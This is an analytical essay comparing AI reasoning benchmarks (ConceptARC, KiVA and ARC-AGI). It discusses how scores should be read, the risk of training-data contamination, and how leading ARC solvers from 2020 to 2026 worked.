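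The near misses are useful evidence because the averages alone are ambiguous. A solver that gets 15 of the 30 test inputs in a group right may have solved five tasks completely and failed the other five, which would suggest that its rules work only in certain situations. Or it may have got one or two inputs right in every task, which would look more like a solver that usually has roughly the right idea but applies it unreliably. Moskvichev and colleagues published the results for every test input, so anyone can check which pattern holds, but their argument relies on the group averages.

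### A second chance for GPT-4

The original prompt contained the grids and a request to complete the pattern, with almost no explanation. Mitchell and colleagues added detailed instructions and a solved example. When GPT-4 gave a wrong answer, they asked for a different one, up to three guesses in total.

GPT-4's average rose to 33%. In the first study, it had scored 19% at temperature zero and 25% at temperature 0.5, where temperature controls how random its answers are. One likely reason for the difference is that a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer every time, so extra attempts help very little. The new study solved this problem by asking for a different answer, and GPT-4 scored 33% at both settings. The first study had therefore understated what GPT-4 could do, but the new score was still far below the human average.

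People had seen the puzzles as pictures, so Mitchell and colleagues also tested GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. To limit costs, they used only the minimal tasks, with 48 test inputs. GPT-4V solved at most 25% of them, compared with 69% for the text version. It could not reliably translate a picture of a grid into colour names or numbers, so the researchers let it describe its answers in words. Its low score may reflect poor vision as much as poor reasoning.

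The text results on the minimal tasks are more informative because they let us compare the simplest version of each concept with the ordinary ones. GPT-4 fell from 69% on the minimal tasks to 33% on the rest, and the winning Kaggle program fell from 81% to about half. People fell only from 95% to 91%, though the 95% includes people whom the researchers later excluded, so the drop among careful participants was probably somewhat larger. These results are the best evidence in either study for the argument about variation, because the machines often failed the ordinary tasks after handling the same concept in its simplest form, while people found the ordinary tasks only slightly harder.

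### How much ten tasks can show

Ten tasks are a small sample of everything one could do with a concept. Each group has 30 test inputs, but the three in each task share a rule, so they provide less information than 30 independent inputs would. If we treat the ten tasks as the sample, a score of 50% has a standard error of up to 16 points. The winning program's 57% on "inside and outside" is therefore not meaningfully better than its 50% on "center". The 40-point gap between people and that program is much more reliable because it is based on all 160 tasks.

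Results on the larger set of tasks from Mondorf and colleagues show how much the choice of tasks can matter. The reasoning model Qwen3.5-27B got 91% of the original "count" inputs right but only 33% of the new ones. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that this may be because the original tasks usually show the count as a separate bar, while theirs draw it as coloured bars or stripes over the input grid. If so, the original score was a poor guide to the model's ability to count in general. That is a reason not to read much into a single row of the 2023 table, but the drop is also what Mitchell and colleagues would expect from a solver with a fragile grasp of counting.

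The concepts overlap too. Mondorf and colleagues divide them into eight that determine which things a rule applies to, such as "inside and outside", and eight that determine what to do with those things, such as "count". Some overlap is unavoidable, because a task about insides has to involve doing something with whatever is inside. If the task is to count the objects in a container, a solver may fail because it can't count.

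The best reply is that the other demands vary within a group while the main concept stays the same. A solver that is bad only at counting should fail the few "inside" tasks that involve counting and pass the others. With ten tasks per group, this diagnosis is rough but still useful. The solver in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) scored 20.5% overall, but its group scores revealed two kinds of weakness that the overall score could not. It did poorly on groups such as "clean up" and "complete shape", where it had to infer missing or obscured parts of objects, and on groups such as "count" and "order", which required more explicit reasoning.

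The tasks have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. The first GPT-4 result is probably reliable because the tasks were new at the time, but later scores are more doubtful. The reasoning models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54% on the original tasks and 31% on the new ones, even though the researchers judged the new tasks to be no harder. Training on the old tasks could explain the gap, but so could differences between the two sets, such as how the tasks display a count. The models ranked similarly on both sets, so the original tasks still seem useful for comparing models, even if the scores are inflated.

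Moskvichev and colleagues also admit that a few test inputs have more than one reasonable answer, and that a few tasks can be solved just by copying the input. They argue that no shortcut is likely to work for most of a group. That is a good reason to trust a high score, but a solver that gets a third of a group right could have relied on shortcuts for much of its score.

Even a perfect score on ConceptARC would not show that a system has a concept in Mitchell's sense. Mitchell's blog post *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI* gives the example of "on top of". A cat can be on top of a television, but a person can also be on top of a social hierarchy or on top of their work. ConceptARC varies the objects and the rules, but all its tasks use grids. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) applied the method to other kinds of puzzle, testing people and GPT models on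 variants of letter-string analogies, digit matrices and story analogies.

In 2023, Moskvichev and colleagues wrote that good performance across a range of variations would be "strong evidence" of a generalisable understanding. In a later study by Beger and colleagues, which Mitchell and Moskvichev co-wrote, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 77% of the text versions right on its first attempt, compared with 73% for people working from pictures. The researchers also examined the rules o3 gave for its answers, and they did not conclude that it understood the concepts as people do. A later review, *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines*, likewise calls for examining how a system solves its tasks, as well as testing its accuracy and robustness to variations. This is sensible, but it implies that accuracy across ten variations is weaker evidence of understanding than ConceptARC's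 designers first thought.

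## KiVA and the view that tests should start from what young children can do

ConceptARC's designers made their puzzles easy so that failures would be easier to interpret. KiVA's designers, who include the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and the computer scientist Kate Saenko, went further. They think a test of visual analogy should start with analogies that three-year-olds can already make. In one of their puzzles, a toy duck makes a quarter-turn, and the solver has to pick the picture in which a toy boy makes the same turn. If a model can't do that, it is hard to learn much from its failures on more elaborate puzzles.

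### Three objections to grid puzzles

Yiu and colleagues object that ARC and ConceptARC use grids of coloured cells, which are unlike anything people deal with in daily life and not much like the images multimodal models train on. A low score on these benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model would reason about ordinary scenes.

The KiVA paper also objects to the rules in grid puzzles, which may combine several ideas, such as extracting a shape and then moving its cells in a way the designer made up. People don't need that skill in everyday life, and they can show that they reason by analogy without it.

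Their last complaint is that when a solver produces the wrong grid, the score doesn't show whether the solver misread the demonstrations, chose the wrong rule, or found the right rule but drew the grid incorrectly.

The complaint about rules applies less to ConceptARC, where most tasks focus on one idea. Chollet and colleagues can also partly answer it for ARC-AGI-2. In their human study, people could solve every task without prior training, so the rules can't require special knowledge. But an adult may work out a strange rule on the spot and still never have any use for it, whereas Yiu and colleagues want to test skills that people use constantly.

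The skills KiVA tests were chosen from developmental psychology. The KiVA paper cites studies of size perception in newborns and colour discrimination in one-month-olds, and experiments in which preschool children reasoned by analogy about simple changes to objects. It argues that children learn to draw analogies from simple things in familiar settings rather than from abstract patterns. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, note that people learn in childhood to solve analogies such as "body is to feet as table is to what", and appear to transfer the ability to pictures easily.

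Yiu and colleagues conclude that AI research should start with the same simple tasks before moving on to advanced ones. I think this is the weakest step in the argument, because machines have not acquired abilities in the human order. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, years before any computer could reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. A test of early human skills can show whether a machine has those skills, but the machine may not need them to have others.

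### The case for unfamiliar puzzles

ARC's defenders can reply that KiVA's familiar material is a weakness. If intelligence is skill acquisition, a test should give the solver something it has not practised. A multimodal model has seen many pictures of toys in different sizes and colours and can draw on them when it takes KiVA, so a good score is weak evidence that it can learn a new rule.

Yiu and colleagues argue that a model can't "cheat" on KiVA by relying on its training data, since the same object may change in different ways on different trials. This keeps a model from relying on memory of particular objects, but it could still rely on memory of the changes themselves, which come from a short, fixed list.

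Failures are more informative when the test material is familiar. A model may fail an ARC task because it has never seen anything like it, but unfamiliarity can't explain a failure to match two toys that have both doubled in size.

### What changes in the pictures

The pictures come from existing collections of 3D models of household objects and toys. Each object stands alone on a blank background and changes in ways that real toys rarely do, so the pictures are less natural than their source may suggest. KiVA has 1,400 items, 100 for each of 14 kinds of change in five domains. A harder version, KiVA-adults, has 2,900 items covering 29 kinds.

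| Domain | Changes in KiVA | Added in KiVA-adults |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | The object turns red, green or blue | Yellow and grey |
| Size | It doubles or halves in both height and width | Height or width changes alone |
| Number | One or two objects appear or disappear | The number doubles, triples, halves or falls to a third |
| Rotation | It turns 90 degrees either way, or 180 degrees | Turns of 45 and 135 degrees |
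| Reflection | It flips across one of two axes | It flips across both |

(Flipping a picture across both axes gives exactly the same result as turning it 180 degrees, so a solver who calls that change a rotation has a case.)

KiVA-adults also changes the toys' starting orientation. In KiVA, the duck and the boy both start upright. In a KiVA-adults example from Yiu and colleagues' code release, each toy turns 45 degrees, but the duck starts 135 degrees from upright and the boy 90 degrees.

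The aligned starting points in KiVA allow a solver to use an unintended rule. Suppose two ducks become three, and the solver must choose among pictures that each start with two boys. The intended rule is "one more", but "ends up with three" always gives the same answer, so a solver could ignore the "before" pictures and just match the "after" ones. In KiVA-adults, there might be four boys at the start, and then only "one more" works.

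### One trial in three steps

Each KiVA trial has one demonstration. Before seeing it, adults and models read that the change will involve size, orientation, number or colour, whereas ARC solvers get no list of possible changes.

Suppose the duck turns 90 degrees clockwise. The solver first says what changed, choosing from three domains and "no change", so a random guess is right 25% of the time. If it correctly picks orientation, it then says how the orientation changed, for example by choosing from a clockwise quarter-turn, an anticlockwise quarter-turn and a half-turn. A random guess at this step is right 33% of the time. A solver that gets the first step wrong skips the second.

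Every solver then takes the last step, visual extrapolation, regardless of its earlier answers. It sees three before-and-after pairs of the boy and picks the one that shows the same change as the duck, again with a 33% chance of guessing right. These chance levels leave out the "doesn't apply" option that each step also offers. A solver that guessed at every step would get all three right about once in 36 trials.

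ARC requires the solver to produce the result. In this KiVA example, each option shows the boy before and after a change, so the solver only has to recognise which of the three changes matches the one it has just seen.

An experimenter read the questions aloud to the children and presented the test as a mission for a "picture detective". Children earned pretend coins for right answers and exchanged them for stickers, while adults earned a cent per right answer on top of their pay. Developmental psychologists had reworded the questions so that a three-year-old could follow them, and the new wording did not help adults or models.

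### Children, adults and four early models

Yiu and colleagues tested 250 adults and 42 children aged three to five. Each child did ten trials, two per domain, so the group's score in each domain is based on 84 answers. The children's average age was just over four, and the results combine all ages, so the claim that three-year-olds can solve KiVA is a little stronger than this sample alone supports.

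The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4V and o1 (GPT-o1 in the paper) and two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS. The newest was a December 2024 version of o1, so the results are for an early generation of multimodal models.

The models were fairly good at identifying what had changed, and o1, GPT-4V and MANTIS did better than the children at recognising changes of colour and rotation. But the models generally did worse at identifying how the object had changed, and worse still at extrapolation, where LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS did no better than chance. Adults were nearly perfect at every step. The children performed well above chance at describing the changes and could usually apply them to new objects.

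The steps are not quite comparable. A solver reaches the second step only on trials where it got the first one right, so errors in the first step cannot explain a drop in the second. Extrapolation includes all the trials, even those where the solver misidentified the change, so some of the further drop is to be expected. But a guess is more likely to be right in the later steps, which should have raised scores.

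Models did better on colour and size than on number, rotation and reflection. Even o1 did worse than the children on number and reflection. Across the 14 kinds of change, o1 tended to make more errors where children did too and where adults took longer to answer. Yiu and colleagues point out that the human visual system processes colour and size early, while counting and mental rotation take more effort. They caution that similar results don't mean that models and children work the same way.

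I wouldn't read much into the correlation with children, who gave only about 30 answers for each kind of change. The correlation may also arise because some changes are easier to see. For example, turning a duck red changes its appearance much more than mirroring it does.

On KiVA-adults, o1 came close to adults only on colour. Colour is also the only domain where the "after" picture is enough to work out the answer even when the starting points differ, because the rule is always that the object turns a certain colour. A solver that matched end results would do well on colour and badly elsewhere, roughly as o1 did. Colour may just be easy, and Yiu and colleagues did not test whether o1 was matching end results, but their results can't rule it out.

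The children who took the easier version may also have been matching end results. Yiu and colleagues tried KiVA-adults on ten other children, and none beat chance, but turns of 45 degrees and tripled numbers may be too hard at that age. The 42 children's answers to the verbal questions count against the matching explanation, since a child who can say how the picture changed must have looked at it both before and after the change.

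### Changes that weren't there

For each type of change, Yiu and colleagues altered a random 10% of the trials so that the object stayed the same. LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS reported a change every time. GPT-4V correctly answered "no change" only in trials about size. o1 got the first two steps right in every domain but had trouble picking the new object that stayed the same when the wrong options involved reflection or number.

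This casts doubt on some of the good scores at the first step. A model that never answers "no change" is choosing among only three of the four options, so on ordinary trials it will be right a third of the time by guessing. This may be part of why MANTIS beat the children.

Each trial ran three times with the options in a different order, and the models often changed their answers, especially in extrapolation about number, rotation and reflection. A model that had found the rule and could see the pictures clearly should choose the same one in any order.

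### Knowing the rule and still failing

The three steps are meant to show where a solver goes wrong. They worked reasonably well for o1, which extrapolated better in every domain on trials where it had first described the change correctly. For GPT-4V, this was true only for colour and size.

Yiu and colleagues then told the models exactly what the change was in a tenth of the number, rotation and reflection trials. The models still did badly at extrapolation, so they had some difficulty besides finding the rule. The experiment doesn't settle what it was. They may, for example, have known that the boy should turn clockwise but failed to see which picture showed this.

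Asking the earlier questions can also change the result. The researchers gave another 200 adults, 20 children and o1 only the final step of the number, rotation and reflection tasks. These adults were as accurate as those who took the full test, but slower. Children did worse, which suggests that putting the change into words helps them. For o1, the questions helped with rotation, hurt with reflection and made no difference with number. The full test therefore measures what children can do with some help, though the models get the same help.

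Changing the prompts did not improve the models' performance. The researchers had them write code for each change, reconsider their answers, write instructions for themselves, and study two solved examples for each domain. Trying different backgrounds and crops with LLaVA-1.5 did not help either. Supplying the pictures separately instead of as one combined image did help o1, but only on colour, size and number.

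Li, Chickering and colleagues (2026), in *VISANALOG*, found a neater way to separate the steps. Their test has 617 questions about photographs. The solver sees one photograph before and after between one and four edits, such as a rotation, a zoom or a shift in hue. It then answers a multiple-choice question about how a second photograph would look after the same edits. For two open models, the researchers also asked each question with the edits spelled out, and again with the finished picture in view. These are the scores of one of them, InternVL3.5-38B, as percentages:

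| Number of edits | Must infer the edits | Knows the edits | Sees the finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3 | 70.8 | 80.5 |
| 2 | 32.1 | 70.4 | 79.2 |
| 3 | 21.7 | 62.4 | 77.7 |
| 4 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 80.0 |

With one to three edits, knowing the edits closed between two-thirds and four-fifths of the gap between the first and last columns, so the model's main problem was working out what had changed. Applying the change became a bigger problem as the number of edits increased, and with four edits it accounted for half the gap.

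Knowing the rule helped InternVL3.5 much more than it helped the models tested on KiVA. Several differences could explain this, including that InternVL3.5 is newer and that it answered in sentences, whereas KiVA requires matching one picture with another.

The VISANALOG results also bear on the complaint about unnatural material. Its puzzles use photographs, but OpenAI's o3 still fell from 77.4% with one edit to 30.7% with four, not much above the 25% expected from guessing. People stayed at 90% or above, although this comes from a check of only 40 questions in which two people settled their disagreements. Some of the edits, such as swapping two quarters of the photograph, are as arbitrary as anything in ARC, so VISANALOG addresses the complaint about material but not the one about rules.

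### Later models

Scores on KiVA have improved since the first study, at least for some models. Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, ran 700 KiVA trials and counted a trial as correct only if the model got every step right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76.0%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 35.1% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 30.7%.

This scoring is strict, since a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each step right would get only 73% of trials completely right. The figures therefore can't be compared with those of Yiu and colleagues, who scored each step separately. But 76% is far above the roughly 3% expected from guessing, so the early results are a poor guide to what multimodal models can do.

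The gap between Gemini and Claude is surprisingly large for two models released in the same year. Das and colleagues also gave the models hints from a separate program that looks for known patterns. With these hints, Claude's score rose to 51.0%, GPT-4o's to 42.0% and Gemini's to 79.0%. Claude could evidently do many of the trials once a hint pointed it towards the right kind of change. But the researchers had to write a new set of patterns for KiVA by hand, so some of the improvement is due to their own knowledge of the test. They also warn that the models may have been trained on KiVA, which is public.

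There seem to be no published KiVA scores for the leading models of 2026, so we don't know whether they still fall short of children. On BabyVision, another test of visual tasks that small children find easy, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus 14.2%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. Newer models have also replaced both.

The split between domains also appears in models that answer with pictures. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) had Google's video model Veo 3 fill in the missing fourth picture of KiVA analogies, with 50 items for each of four domains. It could complete analogies about colour and size, but on rotation and reflection it scored below the 33% expected from chance, which suggests that it was consistently making the wrong change rather than guessing.

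Yiu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a vision model that was never trained on text. It did better on colour and size than on number and space, so the trouble with spatial changes is unlikely to come only from having to put them into words.

### A small network that learned the list

In 2025, researchers from Berkeley and Google DeepMind ran the KiVA Challenge, a competition whose *Terms and Conditions* offered up to four prizes of up to $1,000. It was a guest track at a workshop on machine perception, as Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) report in *Perception Test 2025*.

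The competition had three levels, the easiest of which was KiVA itself. At the moderate level, the new object also differed from the demonstrated one in a feature such as size or orientation, and at the hardest level it differed in two such features. The hardest level drew on KiVA-compositionality, a program that Yiu and colleagues released to combine changes from several domains, so that an object might turn and grow at once.

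Salvà Soler took second place with a network of 22.7 million parameters, far smaller than the models above. The network, described in *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA Challenge* (Salvà Soler, 2025), builds on one already trained on ordinary images. It represents the before-and-after change in the demonstration and in each of the three options as a list of 512 numbers, then picks the option whose list is most similar to the demonstration's. It is trained to make the right option more similar to the demonstration than each wrong one by a set margin.

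The network scored 100% at the easy and moderate levels and 95% at the hardest, where it had the most trouble with counting. There seem to be no published scores for general-purpose models on KiVA-compositionality, so there is nothing to compare the 95% with.

This is good evidence for the objection that KiVA tests little novelty. The network trained on about 1.3 million examples, nearly all generated by KiVA's own code, so it had ample opportunity to learn the possible changes before it saw any test trials. A solver that already knows KiVA's 14 kinds of change needs less than four bits of information to identify which one applies, if all are equally likely. Chollet wanted test designers to avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new data at will, and KiVA does not meet that requirement.

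Yiu and colleagues could fairly answer that they wanted to know whether models trained on huge numbers of images and texts had picked up some basic visual skills, not to measure skill acquisition. Results from a network built specially for KiVA are no evidence either way on that question, but they do show that the pictures contain everything a solver needs, so unclear images can't explain the general models' failures.

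A high KiVA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the model was trained, but a low score is informative regardless of training. ARC is closer to the reverse, because a high score is harder to explain away and a failure could have many causes.

| | ARC | ConceptARC | KiVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A few per task | A few per task | One per trial |
| What is new at test | The rule, which differs from task to task, and the grid | The setting and the rule, built around one of 16 known concepts | The object; in KiVA-adults, also its starting colour, size, number or orientation |
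| Answer format | Build the whole grid | Build the whole grid | Choose from a list at each of three steps |
| Chance of guessing right | Almost none | Almost none, though copying the input solves a few tasks | 25% for what changed, 33% for how, 33% for extrapolation |
| What a failure can reveal | That the solver did not produce the exact answer, but not why | Which concepts a solver handles unreliably, if it fails several tasks in a group | Whether the solver had trouble noticing the change, specifying it or applying it |

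## How ARC puzzles were solved and where the skill came from

The best score on ARC's original puzzles rose from about 20% in 2020 to 98.5% in 2026. Some of that rise may come from solvers that are better at finding a rule in a few demonstrations, which is what Chollet wanted to measure. But developers have also supplied more in advance, including hand-written operations, millions of practice puzzles and enough computing power to try many answers. We can't separate these sources from the scores alone, but comparing the methods helps somewhat, because they differ in how much work is left until the solver sees the puzzle.

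Which tasks a solver faced also matters. A model may have trained on the public evaluation tasks, whose answers anyone can download, but memorization is a less likely explanation for a good score on the semi-private or private tasks.

### Searching through hand-written operations

According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), most of the best entries in the 2020 Kaggle contest searched for a program written in a small language of grid operations. For the puzzle of the three bars, the language might contain "split the grid into objects", "pick the tallest" and "paint it red". The solver tries single operations first, then chains of two, then longer ones. It runs each chain on the demonstrations, keeps any that reproduce every output, and applies one of those to the test input.

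Icecuber, the winning entry, has 142 operations, which allow about 20,000 chains of two and 400 million chains of four, so the search slows quickly as rules get longer. Icecuber solved about a fifth of the private tasks. When Chollet and colleagues later compared solvers on the semi-private sets, it scored 17.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

A search program learns from the demonstrations which chain of operations fits them, but its programmer has already done most of the thinking by choosing the operations. If none of them compares heights, the program is unlikely to find "tallest" however long it runs.

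Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a 2026 solver that still uses program search, without any neural network. It looks for the program that best compresses the demonstrations, and uses pattern-matchers based on core knowledge to decide which programs to try. AlexNot solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per task. This is much better than Icecuber's result, but Icecuber was tested on hidden tasks, while Case and Danger could look at the tasks AlexNot was tested on.

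### Training on the puzzle itself

By 2024 the leading contest teams were using language models that kept learning during the test. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, summarise the method of the ARChitects, the team that won that year. The team first trained a language model to write grids as text. For each test task, the solver then did the following:

1. It trained the model again on that task's demonstrations.
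2. It generated candidate answers piece by piece, following every continuation that the model considered likely enough and dropping the rest.
3. It showed the model each candidate in several rotated or mirrored versions and chose the one that the model rated as most likely overall.

The first step is *test-time training*. A task has only about three demonstrations, so developers usually make more practice puzzles from them. They can hide the output of one demonstration and have the model predict it from the others. They can also swap the task's colours, or rotate and mirror the whole task to get eight versions, including the original. Three demonstrations therefore yield 24 practice puzzles without any colour swaps.

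This gives the model more training examples but no more evidence about which rule is intended. If you turn the puzzle of the three bars on its side, "tallest" becomes "widest" and "leftmost" becomes "topmost", and both rules still fit. If a model applies the intended rule, its bias toward that rule must come from its earlier training or its design.

The ARChitects scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks, under contest limits that allowed about ten cents' worth of computing per task. Their method, test-time training, is skill acquisition in a fairly literal sense, since the demonstrations change the model's weights. But it relied on a model already trained on grid puzzles, and it transferred poorly to ARC-AGI-2, where the same system scored 2.5%.

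### o3 and long chains of reasoning

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks without separate training for each puzzle, at a cost of about $200 per task. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. OpenAI did not publish its full method, but reasoning models generally learn from chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. On an ARC puzzle, such a model can propose a rule in words, check it against each demonstration and try another if it fails.

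In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues describe a chain of reasoning as a program written in ordinary language. On this view, o3 is also searching for a program, but it uses what it learned in training to choose which ones to try. The chains vary widely in length. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one), while the company's Deep Think system used 138,000 to solve the same task.

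Extra computing raised o3's score by 12 percentage points, but o3 solved three-quarters of the tasks without it. o3's training is more important for explaining the result. ARC Prize's announcement said that OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training tasks. The rules allowed this, but OpenAI did not release a score for a version without ARC training, so nobody outside the company could tell how much difference the ARC training made.

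The o3 that the public could use was a different version. At its medium setting, it scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Programs that learn from failed programs

Other developers have language models write a program for each puzzle. They can run the program on the demonstrations and reject it if any output is wrong. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that passed.

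SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, adds learning to this process. A language model writes programs and revises them based on their errors. SOAR then trains the model on the record of these attempts and starts again with the improved model. Even failed programs can serve as training examples, because a program that gives the wrong outputs for its own puzzle is a correct solution to a different puzzle that has those outputs.

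SOAR solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, according to the results page by Chollet and colleagues. (Their technical report gives 52% as the improvement, which seems to be a mistake.) SOAR used no hand-written grid operations or collection of human solutions. It improved by learning from its own attempts, though the model could already write Python when it started.

*How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes Jeremy Berman's solver, which uses English instructions instead of Python. Grok-4 first writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. If none gets every demonstration right, the solver revises the best five separately, and if that fails, it combines ideas from the best five into five new sets. It therefore makes at most 40 attempts per task, compared with the millions of chains in a blind search. So few attempts can be enough because the language model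 generates sensible rules from the start.

In either version, a program can get every demonstration right and still follow an unintended rule, such as "leftmost" in the three-bar puzzle.

### Small networks that know only ARC

A language model is trained on so much text that it is hard to tell what it learned from any one puzzle. This is easier to tell with small networks trained only on ARC-style puzzles.

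The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft of the answer and a scratchpad, which is a list of numbers. It updates the scratchpad several times, using the puzzle, the draft and the scratchpad's current contents, and then revises the draft. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times. TRM scored 45% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on those of ARC-AGI-2.

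*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, that got almost the same result without TRM's loop. Mithil Vakde trained it from scratch for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, using the training puzzles and the demonstrations from the evaluation puzzles. The test outputs of the evaluation puzzles stayed hidden. The 67 cents covered the whole public evaluation set of 400 tasks, at a cost of less than a fifth of a cent each. On ARC-AGI-2 the network scored 7%.

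CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is a 76,000-parameter network trained from scratch on each puzzle. Training penalises it for every bit of information it needs to describe the puzzle's grids and for every mistake in rebuilding them. To keep the total penalty low, the network has to use the puzzle's regularities. Its answer is the grid it generates for the missing output. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. CompressARC solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2's.

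Those 20% are the clearest evidence that a machine can acquire an ARC skill from the demonstrations alone. However, Liao and Gu designed the network so that if you rotate a puzzle or swap its colours, the network's answer changes in the same way. This design builds in useful knowledge of how ARC rules behave, which would count as a prior in Chollet's formula.

| Solver | What it had before the puzzle | What it did with the puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 score |
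|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber (2020) | 142 hand-written operations | Searched for a chain that fits | 17.0%, semi-private |
| The ARChitects (2024) | A language model trained on ARC-like tasks | Trained further on the demonstrations | 53.5%, private |
| o3-preview (2024) | Very broad training, including public ARC tasks | Reasoned at length | 75.7% or 87.5%, semi-private |
| SOAR (2025) | A language model that can write code | Wrote and revised programs, and trained on the attempts | Up to 52%, public |
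| TRM (2025) | Training on ARC-style puzzles only | Revised a draft answer up to 16 times | 45%, public |
| CompressARC (2025) | An untrained network with built-in symmetries | Trained on that puzzle alone | 20%, public |

The small networks solve up to almost half of ARC-AGI-1 without language or facts about the world. But TRM and Vakde's network, which had other ARC puzzles to learn from, score more than twice as high as CompressARC, which did not. Vakde says that every concept in the evaluation set also appears in the training set, as Chollet intended, so practice on ARC helps a lot.

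### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

Chollet and colleagues released ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025. It uses the same kind of grids and has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) of 120 tasks each. A solver now gets partial credit for a task if it answers some of the test inputs correctly.

The designers mainly changed the rules. They left out puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each task, as Case and Danger explain. For example, the tallest bar might turn red and the shortest might then slide to the edge of the grid. If each rule takes a chain of three operations, Icecuber would have under 3 million chains to try for either rule alone, but about 8 trillion for the two together. Some tasks also use a symbol whose meaning the solver has to work out from the demonstrations.

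Scores fell sharply after the change. In May 2025, no system that Chollet and colleagues listed scored above 3.0% on the semi-private tasks, and they treat scores below 5% as noise. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* compared seven systems with scores on both versions and found that all seven did worse on ARC-AGI-2.

These drops show how narrow the earlier skill was. The ARChitects' model had been trained intensively on ARC-like puzzles and was as familiar with the format as any solver could be, but that was not enough to solve most of the new tasks. Its score fell from 56.0% on the earlier semi-private set to 2.5% on the new one.

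### From 24% to 91% on the same hardware

The first contest on ARC-AGI-2 ended in November 2025. NVARC won with 24.03% on the private tasks, at 20 cents per task. It followed the ARChitects' design, further training a language model of up to 4 billion parameters on each test task. Its developers had first trained the model on 3.26 million samples, derived largely from artificial puzzles. They also trained it on ConceptARC's tasks, so a high ConceptARC score from such a model would mean little.

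Commercial models scored higher than this but cost more. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system by the company Poetiq in which a model writes code for each puzzle, and the surrounding software, called a *harness*, runs the code, checks it, has errors fixed and combines several attempts. With the harness, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached 52.9% at $1.90 per task without a harness, according to the LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

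By mid-2026 several systems had passed 85% on the public evaluation tasks. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports 87.8% at $3.98 per task for its own harness and cites 95.1% at $8.71 per task for a harness by the company Imbue. Both harnesses use Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper warns that the public tasks may have been in the underlying models' training data.

The 2026 contest was a better test because entries had to run offline on modest hardware. Its target was 85% on the private tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisers had promised the grand prize to the best team, whether or not it reached the target, because this was the last year for these puzzles.

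They did not need the exception. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results of 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score.

Nguyen and Trinh state that the hardware budget was the same as when NVARC scored 24.03%: four Nvidia L4 graphics processors for 12 hours, shared among 240 hidden tasks. The tasks also came with no more demonstrations than before. Most of the gain must therefore have come from better models, trained in advance, and from better software for running them. The training may have made the models better at inferring unfamiliar rules, or it may have made more of the rules familiar.

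Tuning to the hidden tasks is a less likely explanation than it was for ARC-AGI-1. During the contest, entrants see a "public leaderboard", which uses the semi-private tasks despite its name. The private tasks decide the final ranking, so tuning an entry to the leaderboard helps only if the improvement carries over to them.

In 2025, two teams scored lower on the private tasks than on the semi-private ones. NVARC fell from 27.64% to 24.03%, and MindsAI, which placed third, fell from 15.42% to 12.64%. Each set had only 120 tasks, so luck alone could produce gaps of that size.

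### Inside a top-ranked system

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the 2026 public leaderboard. That is a semi-private score, so it isn't directly comparable with Chen's 91.25%.

The system runs several copies of an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as agents. Each agent writes and tests programs that transform the grids in its own workspace. Because the agents work independently, they can try different rules. A refiner stage then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs.

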